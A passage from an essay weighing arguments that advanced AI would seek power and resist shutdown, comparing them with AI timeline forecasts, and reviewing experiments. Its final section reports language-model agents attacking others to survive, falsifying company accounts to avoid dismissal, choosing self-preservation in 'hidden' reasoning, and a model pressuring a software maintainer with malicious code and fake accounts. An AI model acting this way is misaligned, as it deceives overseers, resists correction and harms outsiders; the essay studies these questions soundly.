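Survival fits this pattern if a living agent could always do nothing and so bring about whatever its death would have. It isn't guaranteed to fit for Gallow's agents, because they may care about the choice itself and so value doing nothing differently from being dead. Gathering free information also fits, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Tarsney thinks resources such as money fit more loosely, because they would have to help with every possible end.

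Most real choices are harder to compare, because each option closes off something that the other leaves open. Tarsney proves that there is no complete ranking of situations by power such that agents with random goals tend to choose whichever ranks higher.

His proof is easiest to follow with three outcomes, A, B and C. It involves two situations, which I call the veto and the boost. In the veto, the agent rules out one outcome and the other two become equally likely, so ruling out C gives the lottery (1/2, 1/2, 0). In the boost, the agent picks one outcome to make more likely, and picking A gives (3/5, 1/5, 1/5). The table compares an agent that dislikes only C with one that likes only A, when each makes its best choice.

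| Agent | Utility of A, B and C | Best expected utility with the veto | Best expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes only C | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5 |
| Likes only A | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The agent that dislikes only C prefers the veto, and the agent that likes only A prefers the boost. Tarsney's definition of random goals allows a population in which nearly every agent dislikes just one outcome, and also one in which nearly every agent likes just one, with chance deciding which outcome it is for each agent. Any complete ranking of the veto and the boost would therefore conflict with the choices of at least one of these populations. Predicting what the agents will do requires knowing whether they find most outcomes acceptable or only a few.

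This matters less when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning that it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. No agent can do better than absolute power, whatever its goals, but the risk it would take to get that power depends on how well it can do without it. Suppose both agents in the table could bid for absolute power but would get a utility of 0 if they failed. The agent that likes only A can get 3/5 from the boost, so it bids if the chance of success is above 60%. The agent that dislikes only C can already get 1 from the veto, so it never takes the risk.

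Tarsney expects most utility maximisers to seek near-absolute power when they have a chance of getting it, unless their other prospects are already very good or they would have to give up a great deal to seek it. He thinks instrumental convergence may tell us relatively little about how future AIs will behave if they have many rivals, as even the most powerful people do today. Omohundro's examples of poor or defeated systems that accept a change of goals support this view, since those systems have little hope of overpowering anybody.

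### How much power an AI would want

An AI could seek some power without threatening humanity. Thorstad therefore separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

1. Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would be likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

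Thorstad says he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law, whereas Omohundro's chess robot robs banks because its utility function contains only chess. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without destroying every competitor because they may value the welfare of people elsewhere at least modestly.

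Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from somebody. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, and who are so deferential that any of them could get different toppings just by asking. By his definition, each friend has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. He expects power to become at least partly competitive once agents want different things and refuse to give way, but he doesn't prove that an agent seeking power would then disempower others.

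Thorstad's claims refine the distinction that Armstrong and colleagues drew in 2014 between what could happen and what very likely would. The claim that power is useful provides much of the reason to believe that an AI *could* develop the drives, but it doesn't predict what any AI will do. The claim that many agents would pursue power is close to the strong claim. But Armstrong and colleagues counted very strong drives among the assumptions behind the strong claim, whereas Thorstad treats catastrophic power-seeking as a further conclusion that needs its own argument. His division allows someone to think that most advanced AIs would gain power when they had to give up little for it, but doubt that they would give up everything else for it.

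The third claim requires an AI's goals to be wrong in a particular way. An AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea has the wrong goals but threatens nobody. Thorstad suggests that a dangerous AI might care far too little about human disempowerment, or might value something else so much that achieving it would outweigh the harm. Benson-Tilsen and Soares express the same comparison as a gain greater than Δu. Thorstad finds nothing close to this in the known cases of training gone wrong. In one case, an agent meant to open chests with keys collected the keys and ignored the chests. Still, a very capable AI could have so much to gain that even a moderate concern for people might not restrain it.

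People who think the argument supports serious concern can accept most of these objections. Thorstad argues that nobody has shown catastrophic power-seeking to be likely, which is different from showing that it is unlikely. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. The case for concern also assumes that developers will struggle to be very confident, before they release a new agent, that training has removed any default tendency to seek power. Tarsney states this premise but does not defend it. On this view, the count of possible goals gives developers a reason to look for positive evidence that their own AI is safe, even if it doesn't predict what a typical AI will do.

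This is the best reply to Thorstad, but it depends on a probability that the mathematics can't supply. In the invented case, three quarters of the rankings favour staying on, but that isn't an estimate of how many real AIs would resist shutdown. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AIs' goals will be close to random, and he is unsure how hard it will be to give them good ones. Quantifying the danger requires looking at how developers train AIs and what goals the training produces.

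## How far such an argument can be trusted, compared with forecasts of dates

The mathematics doesn't give a probability that a real AI would resist shutdown or seize resources, so any estimate relies partly on judgement. Armstrong and colleagues had reason to distrust expert judgement about AI. They had also studied timeline forecasts, which predict when AI will reach some level, and found them close to useless.

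### Ninety-five dates

Their data came from Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who collected 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation (how widely the dates spread around their average) was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. The dates did not converge over time. More than a third of the forecasters predicted that human-level AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after their forecast, and the forecasts that had already failed showed the same pattern.

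Armstrong and colleagues would have expected poor results anyway. Research on expertise suggests that how well experts judge depends mainly on the task. They do well when a task repeats, they can break it into parts and they soon learn whether they were right. Someone forecasting the arrival of AI faces a unique event and may wait decades for feedback. Dates are even harder to predict if AI needs new ideas as well as hard work. Armstrong and colleagues compared this to guessing when somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers that was still open in 2014.

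Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each forecaster reached the date, and read the 62 entries marked "expert authority" as 62 experts. Ray Kurzweil and four others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong then sorted the forecasts by the forecaster's actual field.

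| Forecaster | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups do seem to differ, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The table can't show which group knows more, since people who expect general AI soon may be more likely to work on it. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but stood by the broader conclusion that experts are bad at predicting when AI will arrive. Sotala's reasons were that experts still disagreed widely, many of their dates had passed without AI, and the psychology of expertise gave reason to expect poor forecasts. That seems right, because the error invalidates a comparison between two groups but doesn't affect the 26-year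 spread in the forecasts as a whole.

### Forecasts since 2014

Recent forecasters get more feedback, because developers and independent testers regularly publish how well new models do on standard tests, but they have still made large mistakes. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

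The least accurate forecast was also about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

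Shorter-term forecasts look better. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median was 20 percentage points too low. People can apparently forecast a well-defined score a few months ahead with some success, but predicting when human-level AI will arrive is a very different task.

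The best recent attempt at such a date is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its panel considered AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming it did, the expert median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. These forecasters are much more open about their uncertainty than most of those in the old database, but their medians are still 21 and 24 years away, within the window that earlier forecasters favoured.

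The panel also predicted the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median predictions were between 3 and 3.5 hours. Before the survey had closed, in May, a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Many of the old forecasts put AI too early, whereas most of the recent misses put progress too late, so moving all timeline forecasts in one direction would not fix them.

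### Checking an argument

If a researcher forecasts a date such as 2045 on instinct, a critic has no reasoning to examine. Even a researcher who calculates the date from trends in computing power must judge how much of it AI will need. Omohundro's argument has separate steps, so a reader can agree that resources help with most goals and still doubt that an AI would turn itself into an expected utility maximiser. People who disagree about the drives can find the step they dispute, and sometimes a proof or a counterexample settles it.

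This is a real advantage, but the argument can still fail, because nobody can be sure of having found all its hidden assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues were looking for them in 2014, yet they repeated Omohundro's version of the expected utility theorem, which overlooks the possibility that an agent has no preference between some of its options. Thornley pointed out the problem nine years later.

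An argument's conclusion can also seem more likely than it is because each step looks plausible. Suppose someone gives each of the four hidden assumptions behind the strong claim an 80% chance of being true. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. They probably aren't independent, since simple goals would make the last two more likely. The strong claim could also be true even if this argument for it fails. Still, a person could find every step convincing and have no good reason to think the conclusion "very likely".

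Forecasts of dates have one advantage over arguments, because they can be checked when the date arrives. Kurzweil's 1999 book made predictions for 2009, and Armstrong and colleagues had nine volunteers assess 172 statements from it. The volunteers judged the predictions true or weakly true in 42% of their assessments, which Armstrong and colleagues thought impressive for such specific claims. A review that Kurzweil had commissioned credited him with 127 out of 147. The difference is a good reason to have someone other than the predictor assess the predictions. The strong claim has no date attached, so there is no set year in which volunteers could assess it in the same way.

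The comparison is also unfair to forecasts of dates if it uses the weak claim, which rules out so little. Armstrong and colleagues make a similar complaint about Bruce Edmonds's result that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. The result still allows a machine to beat every human at everything humans ever do, so it barely limits the future. A forecast that human-level AI will arrive sometime in the next thousand years would be safe for the same reason. The strong claim is about as risky as a timeline forecast, but Armstrong and colleagues found it unproved.

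### Dartmouth and Dreyfus

Two of the other case studies from 2014 show that a predictor's credentials are weak evidence that a prediction is right. The first is the plan for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers included Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed IBM's first mass-produced computer. They proposed that ten people working for two months could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. The plan divided the problem sensibly and acknowledged several difficulties. By Armstrong and colleagues' criteria, it should have been one of the most reliable predictions, but it was badly wrong.

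The Dartmouth group probably went wrong by assuming that these problems resembled the ones they had already solved. Computers could do calculations that only very able people could do, and nobody yet had much reason to think that understanding an English sentence would be harder. Omohundro also relies on a resemblance when he expects all utility maximisers to behave alike. He may be right, but the Dartmouth case shows that highly competent people can group things by a resemblance that turns out not to matter.

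Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, published a combative paper called *Alchemy and AI* in 1965. He predicted that the optimism of the time would fade and that computers would struggle with ambiguous language and context. Armstrong and colleagues found him right about much of this, often for the right reasons. But he also suggested that computers might be near the limit of their abilities and that no one could yet work directly on building intelligent machines. By 2014, computers had beaten the best humans at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Their mathematical work in 2026 makes the limit he suggested look even more mistaken.

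Dreyfus correctly identified a mechanism and then overestimated its strength. Omohundro could have done the same, since the weak claim requires only finding a real tendency, while the strong claim also requires knowing how powerful it is. Two famous cases can't show how often this happens. Armstrong and colleagues advise being less certain, but they don't suggest trusting outsiders over experts, because most outsiders are wrong. In 1965, computer scientists could at least have allowed that Dreyfus might be right and watched whether the disappointments he described continued.

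### Counting failed rebuttals

Armstrong and colleagues call their argument from the critics' failures a "reverse expert-opinion test". One weakness of this test is that, in the 2014 account, the people who found flaws in the objections were the same people who had proposed the theses under attack. They may have been right every time, but Kurzweil's marks for his own predictions show the risk of letting people judge their own claims.

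Even with a neutral judge, the test would be weak. Suppose the thesis is false, but a quick objection from a conference audience has a 90% chance of containing a mistake. Ten such objections would all fail about 35% of the time. If the thesis is true, all ten will fail. Ten failures are less than three times as likely if the thesis is true as if it is false, and the ratio is smaller still if the critics tend to make the same mistake.

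The failures of proposed easy fixes also don't justify moving from the weak claim to the strong one. Such a fix would fail just as surely if one in five advanced AIs developed the drives as if nearly all did.

Thornley found that none of the theorems he reviewed shows that agents must maximise expected utility or risk choosing badly, so the next theorem cited for this claim deserves suspicion too.

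Counting a rebuttal as simply failed can also discard useful information. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a blog post from the Dutch research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects that a chess program searches only among chess moves and that its goal has no meaning outside the game, so no amount of computing power would lead it to rob a bank. This doesn't refute the weak claim, because Omohundro's robot can predict the effects of its actions in the world, and the post concedes that a program able to consider such actions might well find the tactics he describes. But the post correctly identifies a large class of programs that the argument doesn't cover.

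In 2016 Omohundro complained that "very smart people" still disputed his argument, though his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding why a chess robot should avoid being turned off. Some critics called the idea anthropomorphic, and others said that it applied only to evolved systems, or only to systems built on logic. His impatience is justified if they denied that a robot has to be on to play chess. But his nephew had understood only what a robot *should* do, which leaves open what most advanced AIs will do.

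The mathematician Olle Häggström reached a more cautious verdict in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018), which tested the theory against four kinds of objection, including moral realism (the view that there are objective moral truths, which a superintelligent AI might discover and follow) and the untidiness of human motives. Like Omohundro, he thought the critics hadn't refuted the theory, but he didn't count that as a success for it. He found the criticisms "far from conclusive" but thought they justified caution about predictions from the theory, which he also called tentative. He described it as the only framework available for predicting the goals of advanced AI, which is a good reason to work on it but doesn't make it accurate.

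### What language models do

Researchers can now test some of these ideas on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can also act as agents by using software tools. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed such agents on a simulated grid where every action uses energy and an agent that runs out dies. The instructions described these rules and the available actions, including sharing energy and killing another agent to take its energy, but did not tell the agents to survive.

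In the harshest version, two agents started next to each other with little energy and no source of more. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3% of trials. Adding one sentence, which told the agents they were players in a simulation game, cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, but did not change Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The samples are small (the percentages fit six trials per model in each condition), but an agent would hardly sacrifice everything else for a tendency that one sentence can nearly remove.

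In another experiment, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to collect treasure and warned them that the way there crossed a zone of lethal poison. Four of the eight models complied only a third of the time, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. The refusals fit Omohundro's account imperfectly, because his chess robot protects itself so that it can go on playing chess, whereas an agent that stays out of the poison survives without getting the treasure. Masumori and Ikegami suspect that the models picked up habits of self-preservation from human writing, where they are common. If so, an AI could have something like the drives without reasoning its way to them from a goal. That would support the conclusion of the weak claim, but for a reason Omohundro didn't give.

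Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, gave four models the more realistic job of managing a company's accounts for five simulated years, and told them that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal. All four reported accurately in the two profitable years. By the third year of losses, three of them reported false profits in four runs out of five, and the fourth did so in two out of five. A simple instruction meant to prevent this had only a limited effect. The result supports the weak claim, since nobody asked the models to commit fraud. It's less clear that they did it to survive. A model might also falsify a loss because it has learned to please the people it reports to, and the profitable years can't rule this out because the models had no bad news to hide.

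Lu and colleagues then built a test of 1,000 cases, each with an ethical choice that might get the AI shut down and a harmful choice that would preserve it. They asked 20 models to write two sets of thoughts, one for users and one that would supposedly stay hidden, and to make a choice in each. The table shows the share of cases in which each of six models chose self-preservation.

| Model | In the thoughts for users | In the "hidden" thoughts | Refused to choose |
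|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.9% | 92.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 13.4% | 88.9% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 8.5% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 37.3% | 41.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 25.3% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.7% | 0.0% | 67.9% |

Lu and colleagues treat the hidden thoughts as a guide to what a model would really do, which is doubtful because asking for secret thoughts comes close to asking for a character with something to hide. Qwen3-30B Thinking even chose self-preservation far more often in the thoughts meant for users than in the hidden ones. The variation between models is more informative. The two versions of Qwen3-30B are the same size, but only one was trained to reason before answering, and their rates of choosing self-preservation in the hidden thoughts differ by 40 percentage points. Training seems to matter a great deal, as Thorstad's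 objection to counting possible goals would suggest.

Lu and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which some models tried to avoid shutdown or oversight, which again supports the weak claim. Outside the simulations, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 targeted a real software maintainer during a cybersecurity test, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to press for the code's acceptance. No real-world harm resulted, but the incident supports the weak claim's warning that an AI with a limited task may act against outsiders.

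The evidence for the strong claim is mixed at best. If nearly every AI of a generic design had strong drives, rates ranging from zero to over 90% would be surprising. A defender can reply that the models tested are much less capable than the AIs Omohundro had in mind, and that he predicted drives only where designers had not counteracted them, whereas companies train their models to behave well. Both replies are fair, but the second could be used to explain almost any low rate. To test the strong claim properly, researchers would need to compare capable models that differ only in whether they were trained against self-preservation, and see how often the drives appear in those that were not.
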